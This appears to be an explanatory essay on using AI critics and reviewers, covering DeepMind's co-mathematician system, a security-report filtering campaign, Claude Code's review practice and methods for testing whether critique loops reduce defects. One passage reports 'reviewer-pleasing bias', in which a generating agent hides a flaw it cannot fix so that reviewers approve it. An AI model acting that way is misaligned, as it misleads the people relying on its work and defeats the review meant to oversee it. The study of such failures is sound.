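A contest problem always has a solution that a strong student can find within hours. Developers have since built systems for research, where nobody may know whether a statement to be proved is true. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes three agents that write research-level proofs and a fourth, OSVERIFY, that checks them.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind in which a coordinating agent divides a project into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write and run code, or attempt proofs. Each line of work ends in a report, which several reviewer agents examine. The reviewers can check references and the output of code, and they remember earlier rounds. The report is finished only when every reviewer approves it. If it can't pass, the system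 marks the work unfinished and warns the user.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested Google's system on the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%, but in Epoch's standard setup, which limits the number of tokens. The system had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours.

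Zheng and colleagues credit the gain to the combination of parallel work, enforced review and tools. Their examples from a separate, internal set of problems suggest that each helped in some cases. The system solved a tiling problem by translating it into a form that a standard logic solver could handle, and another problem by finding the exact wording of a theorem in the literature. Only the third success involved criticism. Reviewer agents pointed out several logical errors, which the system corrected before it gave the right answer.

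A wrong argument can still reach the right final answer, so the benchmark score provides little information about the system's proofs. Its first users' experience is more informative. The mathematician M. Lackenby asked the system about an open problem on finite groups, and it returned a proof that it had marked as incorrect because a reviewer agent had found a gap. After reading the objection, Lackenby realised how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote a complete proof. A reviewer agent had also suggested the method that the proof used.

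When reviewers must approve a draft unanimously, an agent that can't fix a flawed argument may instead make the flaw harder to find. Zheng and colleagues call this problem "reviewer-pleasing bias" or "false consensus". The resulting approval looks the same as approval of a correct argument. Another early user received proofs of two conjectures about coefficient sequences. The reviewer agents had accepted them, but mathematicians were still checking them in detail when the paper appeared.

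All the system's proofs are in ordinary mathematical language rather than a formal language that lets a program such as Lean check every step. Huang and Yang note that a proof accepted by Lean is certain to be sound, but that formal proofs are long and hard for most mathematicians to read. Lean is a fully outside check. As with any specification, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a formal prover for results that existing libraries of formal mathematics can express.

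### A month of refuting security reports

Security research needs critics because language models produce many plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, and volunteers have to read them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

*Refute-or-Promote* is Abhinav Agarwal's account of a 31-day attempt to filter such reports before anyone sends them. The work covered seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Several agents search for candidate defects, each starting from different material, and must explain why each candidate might be harmless. A candidate then goes through four stages:

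- One agent argues that the defect is real, and two try to refute it without seeing the first agent's reasoning.
- Two agents argue for the defect and three against. Some receive the full background and others only the claim.
- An agent tries to demonstrate the defect on running software.
- A model from a different family reviews a short summary from scratch.

The procedure rejected about 135 of about 171 candidates, or 79%. In two campaigns that used the settled version of the procedure, it rejected 25 of 30, or 83%. These figures measure only how strict the filter was, since a filter that discarded candidates at random could have had the same rejection rate.

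Decisions by outsiders are better evidence that the filter kept real defects. Four surviving candidates received numbers in CVE, the standard public list of security flaws, and maintainers merged eight other security fixes. The C++ standards committee also accepted several corrections. But about 36 security candidates survived, and the paper lists only about a third as many security outcomes, so the share of survivors that were real defects is unclear.

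The false OpenSSL flaw came from an early campaign with more than 80 agents. The paper sometimes attributes the endorsement to all of them and sometimes to ten dedicated reviewers, one of which was a stronger model acting as arbiter. In either case, the agents wrongly assumed that something true of a genuine message is also true of the altered messages an attacker would send. The library rejects the altered messages at a later check, and an attacker learns nothing from how it rejects them. A new agent compiled the library and ran three test cases, and the two results that should have differed if the flaw were real were identical.

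Agarwal partly blames a habit carried over from the work on the C++ standard, where agents could only reason from the text. When working on OpenSSL, they could have run the code at any time. Agarwal made the practical test compulsory after this failure.

The agents made the opposite mistake with lcms2, a colour-management library. They unanimously rejected a real defect with the verdict "DO NOT FILE", arguing that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which nobody could plausibly deliver. Agarwal later asked another agent to search for other ways to trigger the defect. It found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes, and the defect received a CVE number.

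Both unanimous verdicts depended on a premise that no agent had tested, and adding reviewers who accepted the premise didn't help. Agreement is weak evidence mainly when reviewers rely on the same unchecked premise, and a test is then a better use of time than another review. *Refute-or-Promote* concludes that unanimity shouldn't raise confidence by itself, but this is too strong as a general rule, because two particular models in Mahmud's hardware experiment were nearly always right when they agreed.

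Tests can also mislead. One agent wrote a program to demonstrate a leak of secret data in wolfSSL, an encryption library. The program detected a value from its own calculation and reported it as a leak from the library. Agarwal then added a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour, not its own.

The campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, is the clearest example of a second model helping. Models from the Claude family had approved 19 proposed fixes. OpenAI's Codex found errors in three of them and also reported three other bugs that the Claude agents had missed. Further Claude agents hadn't caught these bugs either, which is some evidence against the objection that any extra review would have found something. But 19 fixes is a small sample, consistent with an underlying error rate anywhere from about 3% to 40%. Nobody tested the reverse by giving Claude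 a set of fixes that Codex had approved. Song's controlled comparison found a smaller and uncertain advantage for mixed pairs of models over same-model pairs.

The account has several other limits:

- One person with security expertise chose the targets, guided the agents and overruled some verdicts. No vulnerability came from the agents alone.
- Agarwal changed the procedure throughout, deriving 56 rules from failures in the OpenSSL work. Later successes may reflect those rules, the operator's growing experience or easier targets. About 15 agents found two CVE-listed flaws in libfuse, while more than 80 found none in the Chrome browser.
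- Agarwal never ran the procedure with a stage removed. The share of rejections credited to each stage is a later estimate by one person, and the estimates don't quite fit together. The first two stages would account for about 134 of the 135 rejections, yet the second model alone gets credit for about five.
- Nobody measured recall. The lcms2 defect proves that the procedure rejected at least one real flaw, and there may be others among the remaining rejections.

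*Refute-or-Promote* also cites Song's first comparison of fresh-context and same-session review as direct support for its design, but that result was no longer significant once Song excluded a doubtful run.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how the team checks that much code. Before an engineer submits a change, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the changed lines in a fresh context. After submission, several Claude agents search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. A failed test or an unanswered finding from either review blocks the change.

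@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a summary of the post in the Japanese trade press, reports that the system publishes a finding only if enough voters agree and leaves out comments that concern only style. For each published finding, the code's author must either fix the problem or give a reason for closing the discussion.

A classifier then reads the change and assigns it a level of risk:

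| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

Anthropic's own employees usually use new behaviour first. If it causes trouble, the team can often switch it off without releasing new code.

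The team also had to limit the review loop. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. A reviewer also spent most of its effort on code that predated the change under review. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's blog post about the same process, reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. According to the post, the team also turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score rises. These tests measure recall only on real failures that somebody noticed.

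Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang treats reverts and incidents as a guardrail, because a rise would mean the team had only moved human time from reviewing to repairing. On this measure, having machines do most of the reading did no visible harm.

The figures are much weaker evidence that AI review caused the improvement. There was no comparison group, and several other things could have lowered the share of reverts:

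- The team could switch off a faulty feature or repair it with a further change. Neither counts as a revert, although both follow from a defect that review missed.
- If engineers began to split their work into smaller changes, each one would be less likely to need reverting, even with the same number of defects overall.
- Tests, gradual release and the models that write the code may all have improved during the same months.

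The total number of reverted changes also looks less impressive than the share reverted. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

Anthropic sells a version of this reviewer, which is a further reason for caution. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the March launch announcement, says that the company already ran it on nearly every change. The share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. However, more comments don't necessarily mean fewer defects, and the 1% figure excludes any false findings that engineers didn't mark.

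In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported from a discussion of Claude Code that the team still reviewed critical changes by hand and relied on automated review mainly for the "outer layers" of the product. Any reliability the product has therefore comes from several kinds of checks, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

### One programmer's second-model reviews

The main objection in paddo's post is that every automated reviewer at Anthropic is Claude, so the reviewers that vote on a finding may share a blind spot. The post supports this with figures from paddo's own work, in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews changes that Claude has already reviewed. Claude then checks each finding against the code and discards those it considers false.

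Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, the logs contained 51 second-model reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29, at least one of the bugs was serious. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. One real bug closely resembles the double charge in the payment function. After a payment service timed out, the program counted a refund twice. Codex and Grok found this bug independently.

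These are self-selected records from one programmer who already favoured a second model, and paddo calls them "a signal, not a benchmark". Twelve of the 29 reviews with serious findings concern one large change. Some bugs entered the code between the two reviews, so Claude hadn't missed them. Claude's reviews also ran at medium effort. A small model counted the findings, and paddo checked only some of the counts.

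The larger problem is that the logs contain no matching set of repeated Claude reviews. A second review by Claude might have found many of the same bugs. Claude also decided which findings were real. The second model was there to catch bugs that Claude missed, but if Claude missed a bug because of a misconception, the same misconception could lead it to dismiss the second model's report of that bug.

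paddo's separate tests of code writing come closer to the question of shared blind spots, because existing test suites do the grading. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, no model from any company passed. The first case shows a mistake that repetition with one model didn't remove and a change of model did. The second shows that changing models doesn't always work. But these tests measured whether the models could write the code, not whether they could spot the fault in someone else's.

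### How common the practice is

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and has an interest in making review look like a pressing problem. The question also didn't distinguish between review in the session that produced the code and review in a fresh context.

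Most of these organisations still rely partly on human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying flags protects against false alarms but not against defects the AI reviewer missed. Manual review doesn't catch all of those defects either. Asked how well they understand the AI-generated code, 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

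Few organisations collect the data needed to tell whether their reviews work. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that escape into production, while 30% said theirs track how many tokens their AI tools use.

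## How to test whether a critique loop adds anything

A team can test its critique loop on a few hundred tasks for which it can independently determine the correct results. It runs the tasks through the loop and through cheaper alternatives, then compares the defects left in the finished work. Suppose the shop that asked for the payment function wants to run this test before requiring review of all its code.

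### What to count

The test should measure defects in the delivered work rather than the number of problems the critic reports. In Dong's experiments, one extra sentence in the instructions more than doubled the number of defective programs the critic flagged, but didn't clearly improve the revised code. A function could count as defective if it fails any test in a suite that neither the writing model nor the critic has seen. Almost every draft of a long design or analysis contains something wrong, so for those the test should count the serious defects in each document.

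The unit of analysis should be a task that is independent of the others, such as one function written to one specification. Dong's 110 defective programs came from only 56 problems, so Dong resampled whole problems to calculate the uncertainty, and treated eight passes over a program as repeated measurements of that program. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, points out that treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are. This problem may be common, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

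### The comparison arms

The shop saves a first draft for each task and starts every arm from that draft.

| Arm | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| No review | Delivers the first draft |
| One pass | Gets one critique and makes one revision |
| Several passes | Runs the full loop with the same model as critic |
| Fresh drafts | Spends the full loop's budget on new drafts and picks one |
| Different model | Runs the full loop with another company's model as critic |
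| Outside check | Runs ordinary tests and returns any failures to the generator, without a critic |
| Irrelevant critique | Runs the full loop, but gives the generator critiques of other tasks |

The different model should get the same prompt, materials and number of passes as the original critic, or the shop won't know which change made the difference. In the fresh-drafts arm, the shop may pick a draft only with methods it uses in ordinary work, such as its usual tests. Using the hidden tests to pick the best draft would make this arm look better than it is.

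Tokens are a better measure of the budget than calls, because critiques and revisions differ in length. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had small models write 16 independent answers to each mathematics question, then drew smaller groups from that pool to calculate how accurate a majority vote would be for a given number of tokens. Mirzaei compared each method with a vote that used as many tokens as the method generated, including its critiques and reflections. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did reliably worse, though only two of those results held up after correction for multiple comparisons. A critic that rereads a large repository on every pass may use more tokens reading than writing, so the budget should include input tokens as well.

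A team should also record how often the loop changes anything. The smallest model Mirzaei tested, when using Reflexion, judged its own answer correct on every question, so it never retried. Reflexion scored well for its cost on that model because it was in effect answering each question once.

### Separating the criticism from the extra attempt

A critique loop gives the generator another attempt as well as a critique, and another attempt can help by itself. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the two effects in small coding models. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight further attempts under one of four conditions. It saw only the original task, its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the test output, or the failed program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the failure first.

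| Programs solved (%) | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Original task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a diagnosis first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, returning the test output seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it loses 6.1 points compared with starting afresh. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The test output did not produce a significant gain over a bare notice of failure at any model size.

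Stronger models may do better with feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repairing a program using its error messages with making five fresh attempts. Repair worked at least as well for three of the four models and used fewer tokens for all four. The two methods also used different sampling temperatures, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

In these experiments, tests confirmed a correct program as soon as the model wrote one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly used a checker that accepts only valid solutions to puzzles and planning problems. Repeating the original question until the checker accepted an answer helped about as much as giving the model detailed error reports. Without such a checker, a team has to choose among fresh drafts by some weaker method, so criticism may compare more favourably with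 redrafting.

The irrelevant critique tests whether the content of the criticism matters. It should resemble a real critique, so the shop could use one written for another function of similar length and purpose, with the same number of findings. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) used a similar control for models that write software tests. It kept the template, the number of rounds and the amount of feedback the same, but randomly reassigned the inputs and fault labels so that the feedback no longer fitted the task.

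A generator that acts on an irrelevant critique may break working code, so the real loop could beat this control without repairing anything. The shop should therefore count repairs and breakages separately, and may want to add an arm that only asks the generator to try again.

Before running this control, the shop can check with little effort whether its critic's comments are specific. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test that compared each model-written review of a scientific paper with human comments on a different paper from the same journal and field. If the model's reviews were mostly generic, they would match the wrong paper's comments almost as well as the right one's. The shop could similarly compare the critic's findings on one function with the known defects in another.

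### Building the test set

The test set should contain real defects from past work, planted defects and correct items. Past defects are the most realistic. The shop can find them in incident reports and reverted changes, and restore each function to its state before the repair. But this method leaves out any defect that nobody noticed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) has the same gap. A study could get onto its reference list of 316 eligible studies only if at least one of the original screening workflows had put it forward, so the list could not include a study that all nine sets of screening decisions had missed.

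Planted defects are easier to produce in quantity than real ones and come with a known answer. They are also easier to catch, as Mahmud found with hardware modules, so the shop should report recall on planted and real defects separately. Someone who didn't write the critic's prompt should plant them.

The test tasks should vary in how many defects they contain, and the prompt shouldn't reveal the number. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) used 100 groups of three tasks. The tasks in each group were based on the same source case and had zero, one or two real defects. One of the prompts included a statement that the work "may contain zero, one, or multiple defects." This design can show whether a critic invents faults in sound work and whether it stops looking after finding the first real defect.

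The shop also has to check that its supposedly correct items have no faults. Some of those in Dong's scientific experiments did, such as a column named differently in the data file and its description. Dong found two kinds of fault in small trial runs and two more by reading every flag on a supposedly correct item. The shop should also read every flag on its own correct items.

Items labelled defective need checking too. In Mahmud's first results, most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs written by one code generator, which looked like a shared blind spot. Those misses all came from three modules that failed only because of how the simulator handled a delay. Nine of the twelve critics caught all of that generator's other bugs.

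### Hiding the answers and scoring the findings

The critic must not have access to the hidden tests, the repaired code or the project's later history. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. Leaks are easy to overlook. Dong once tried to have a reviewer recalculate a result without seeing the claimed figures, but the prompt listed two files that contained them.

A critic can flag a defective function for the wrong reason, so the shop needs a rule for what counts as a catch. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores reviewers on documents that contain a clause no longer in force, using three rules. The loosest counts any finding, the next counts only findings that name the affected clause, and the strictest also requires the right reason. For the double charge, the rules would require, in order, any complaint about the function, a complaint about the retry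 loop, and an explanation that a lost reply leads to a second payment. The strictest rule is best for measuring recall, because the generator will act on the explanation in the finding.

Whoever scores the findings should know the true defect but not which arm produced each finding. In Mahmud's audit, two models received the correct and buggy modules and the simulation output, but not the critic's name. They marked each explanation as naming the real defect, alleging one that didn't exist, or being too vague to classify.

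Before the first run, the shop should write down the number of tasks and repeat runs, the main comparison, the scoring rule and how it will treat crashed sessions. Song's first result shows why, because it was significant when Song tested only the first run but not in a later test that averaged all the runs except one of doubtful origin. The shop should also decide how large a gain would justify the cost. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two arms are equally good. To claim that they are, the shop would need to have set in advance the largest difference it would consider unimportant.

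*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two further checks on the measurement itself. The first compares two samples from the same condition, which should show no real difference. If two identical runs of the shop's one-pass arm differ by 5 points, a 6-point gain in another arm isn't convincing. The second adds cases with a known effect, such as defects so obvious that a working critic should always report them.

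### Comparing the arms task by task

Suppose the shop tests its loop on 200 functions, of which 160 are correct before review. These invented counts show what happens to them:

| | Correct after the loop | Defective after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **160 correct first drafts** | 154 | 6 |
| **40 defective first drafts** | 18 | 22 |

The loop repairs 18 functions and breaks 6, so the share that is correct rises from 80% to 86%. The exact McNemar test asks how easily chance could produce such a result. It uses only the 24 functions that changed. If the loop were as likely to break a function as to repair one, each change would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses is 1.13%, and doubling it to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives

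p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 24 functions. An approximate 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points.

Comparing each function with itself makes the test much more sensitive. If the shop had tested two separate groups of 200 and found 80% correct in one and 86% in the other, a standard test would give a *p* of about 0.11. Even with pairing, if the loop's true rates matched these counts, an experiment with 200 tasks would reach significance only about 60% of the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would need nearly 300 tasks.

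This result compares the loop only with no review. The shop should run the same test against fresh drafts and the irrelevant critique, because either might have repaired nearly as many functions. Each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look impressive by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons before ranking models. With six comparisons, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, so a *p* of 0.023 isn't significant. The shop should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, probably the one with fresh drafts.

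From the table, the repair rate is 18/40, or 45%, and the damage rate is 6/160, or 3.75%. According to the break-even formula, the loop would stop helping at these rates once the generator got more than about 92% of functions right at the first attempt.

### A critic that misses nothing

A critic may catch every defect in a small test and still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses among *n* independent defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30 defects, the limit is close to 10%. A critic that misses one defect in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

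In Mahmud's hardware test, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of 114 buggy modules, so the data are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.6%. To show a rate below 1%, a critic would have to catch about 300 defects without missing any. The limit applies only to defects like those in the test, so a test set that has no examples of missing requirements provides no evidence about how often a critic overlooks them.

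### Estimating the defects that nobody found

On live work, the shop doesn't know how many defects exist, but the overlap between two reviewers gives a clue. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. If the first catch contains n₁ animals, the second n₂, and *m* of the second carry marks, the estimated population is

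N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The estimate relies on marked animals making up the same share of the second catch as of the whole population. For reviews, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real defects that two reviewers each find, and *m* is the number both find. Someone has to remove false findings first, because these rarely overlap and would inflate the estimate.

Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the estimated number of defects helps their manager decide whether to inspect it again. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates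 tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

Two reviewers can still give a useful signal. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) found that, in simulated code inspections, a capture-recapture model allowing for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions than never reinspecting. The paper also found that the model works well when its assumptions hold, but language models with shared blind spots violate those assumptions.

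Song's experiment shows how large the error can be, because the true number of planted defects is known. One Claude review found 56 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common. Song didn't use capture-recapture, but applying the formula to these published counts gives

56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

The two reviews together found 85 errors, so the estimate implies that about 17 remained. There were actually 150 errors, and neither review found the other 65. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting an interval instead of a single estimate. A standard 95% interval for the total here runs from about 88 to 115, far below 150, because it allows for chance but not for the wrong assumption.

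The formula assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the other finds it. When both reviewers find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones, the overlap is larger than this assumption predicts. Since the overlap is the denominator, the estimate is too low. In the earlier theoretical example, where 30% of defects were undetectable and each pass found 60% of the total, two passes over 100 defects would have about 51.4 finds in common. The estimate would then be 60 × 60 / 51.4, or about 70, which is the number of detectable defects. Running more passes with that critic would not add the other 30 to the estimate.

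The estimate is even less accurate for two reviews by Claude than for the mixed pair. The formula gives a total of 71 or 77, depending on which of Song's runs supplies the second review, but the true total is 150, of which the two reviews found 64 and missed 86. The formula can also overestimate the total when reviewers specialise. The code reader and requirements checker from the earlier example would each find 60 of 100 defects but have only 27 in common, giving an estimate of 133.

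The shop can therefore treat an estimate from two similar models as a rough minimum for the number of remaining defects. If the estimate is high, another review or test is probably worthwhile, but a low estimate isn't enough to approve the code.

### How many passes are worth paying for

To choose the number of passes, the shop can run the critic eight times on every test item without revising anything. For each number of passes, it calculates the union recall and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct items that at least one pass flags. It should average over every possible selection of that many passes, such as the 28 possible pairs for two passes, as Dong did, so that one lucky first pass doesn't distort the result. It can then plot recall and false rejections against the number of passes.

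The average gain from the last pass equals the number of defective items that exactly one pass flagged, divided by the number of passes times the number of defective items. In Dong's test of short Python functions, 17 of the 110 defective programs were flagged in only one of eight passes, so the average gain from the eighth was 17 / (8 × 110), or 1.9 percentage points. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat if this gain fell below one percentage point.

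A flat curve can be misleading when the later passes nearly repeat the first. The curve for a critic from the generator's own company met Dong's standard, gaining only 0.2 points on the eighth pass, but that critic ran at temperature 0 and its verdict varied between passes on just 3 of the 110 defective programs.

Even a curve that is still rising doesn't show that another pass is worth its cost. For 1,000 items, the total cost is

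missed defects × C_miss + false rejections × C_false + passes × C_pass

where C_miss is the average damage from a missed defect, C_false the cost of investigating a false rejection, and C_pass the cost of one pass over all 1,000 items. The table applies invented prices to Dong's measured rates, with 108 defective programs per 1,000, as in Dong's sample. A false rejection costs £20 and a pass costs £100. The last row combines 20 passes by three models, which reached 48.2% recall and flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

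| Review | Defects missed | Correct programs rejected | Total cost if a miss costs £500 | Total cost if a miss costs £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 0 | £54,000 | £5,400 |
| 1 pass | 96 | 40 | £49,100 | £5,700 |
| 8 passes | 76 | 143 | £41,500 | £7,400 |
| 20 passes, three models | 56 | 321 | £36,400 | £11,200 |

The shop should keep adding passes as long as the next one is expected to save more than it costs, including the cost of its false rejections. At these prices, Dong's eighth pass catches about two more defects and rejects about ten more correct programs, so it pays for itself if a missed defect costs more than about £140. All 20 passes are worth paying for if a missed defect costs £500, but even the first loses money if it costs £50.

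These totals assume that every flag on a defective program leads to a complete repair and that no revision breaks a correct program. The paired experiment measures how often these assumptions fail. When a defect is costly, writing a better test, for example, may prevent more damage than spending the same money on another pass.

### Why a clean last pass is weak evidence

Many critique loops stop when a pass finds no defects. Unless they reach their iteration limit first, these loops end with a clean pass whether the critic is excellent or nearly useless. A clean pass is therefore informative only to the extent that the critic would have flagged a defect if there had been one.

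Dong's critic flagged about a tenth of the defective Python programs in a single pass. A pass that flags nothing therefore lowers the chance that a program is defective only from 10.8% to 10.2%. Requiring a second clean pass doesn't protect against defects that the critic can't detect at all.

One of Dong's study reports passed review on the sixth round. When the same model reviewed the unchanged report under a new prompt, it produced six substantive findings that the earlier rounds had missed. This is a single case, and Dong notes that a seventh round with the old prompt might also have found something new. But it shows that an approved document can still contain faults that the same model can find.

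The shop can check how far to trust a clean pass by occasionally planting a known defect in a copy of its current work and running the copy through the loop. If the critic misses the defect, clean passes on similar code deserve little weight. For ordinary work, it is better to use the cost calculation to fix the number of passes than to continue until the critic finds nothing.

### Learning from failures in use

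Defects found after delivery provide evidence that no test set can. The shop should record how many passes each function had and what they found, then note every later failure. In the shop's first example, 5 of 73 functions with clean reviews were defective, or about 7%. At that rate, about 14 would fail if the shop delivered another 200 functions with clean reviews. If 22 failed instead, the combined count would be 27 out of 273, or about 10%.

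This is still a minimum, because some defects won't have caused a visible failure yet, especially if few customers have used the new code. To get an estimate that doesn't depend on usage, the shop can take a random sample of the functions that passed review and test them much more thoroughly than usual. If it finds no defects in 30 of them, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 10%, again by the rule of three.

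Later failures can also disprove a capture-recapture estimate. If the overlap between two reviewers' findings suggested that 17 defects remained, and users later report 18 different ones, the estimate was too low.

For each defect that escaped, the shop can run the critic another ten times on the delivered version without mentioning the failure. If some of those passes catch the defect, more passes might have prevented it. If none do, the shop should find out what the critic lacked, which might be a requirement, documentation or a test. It can use some of these cases to improve the loop but should keep others hidden for the next comparison, since a critic tuned on a set of defects will do well on them.
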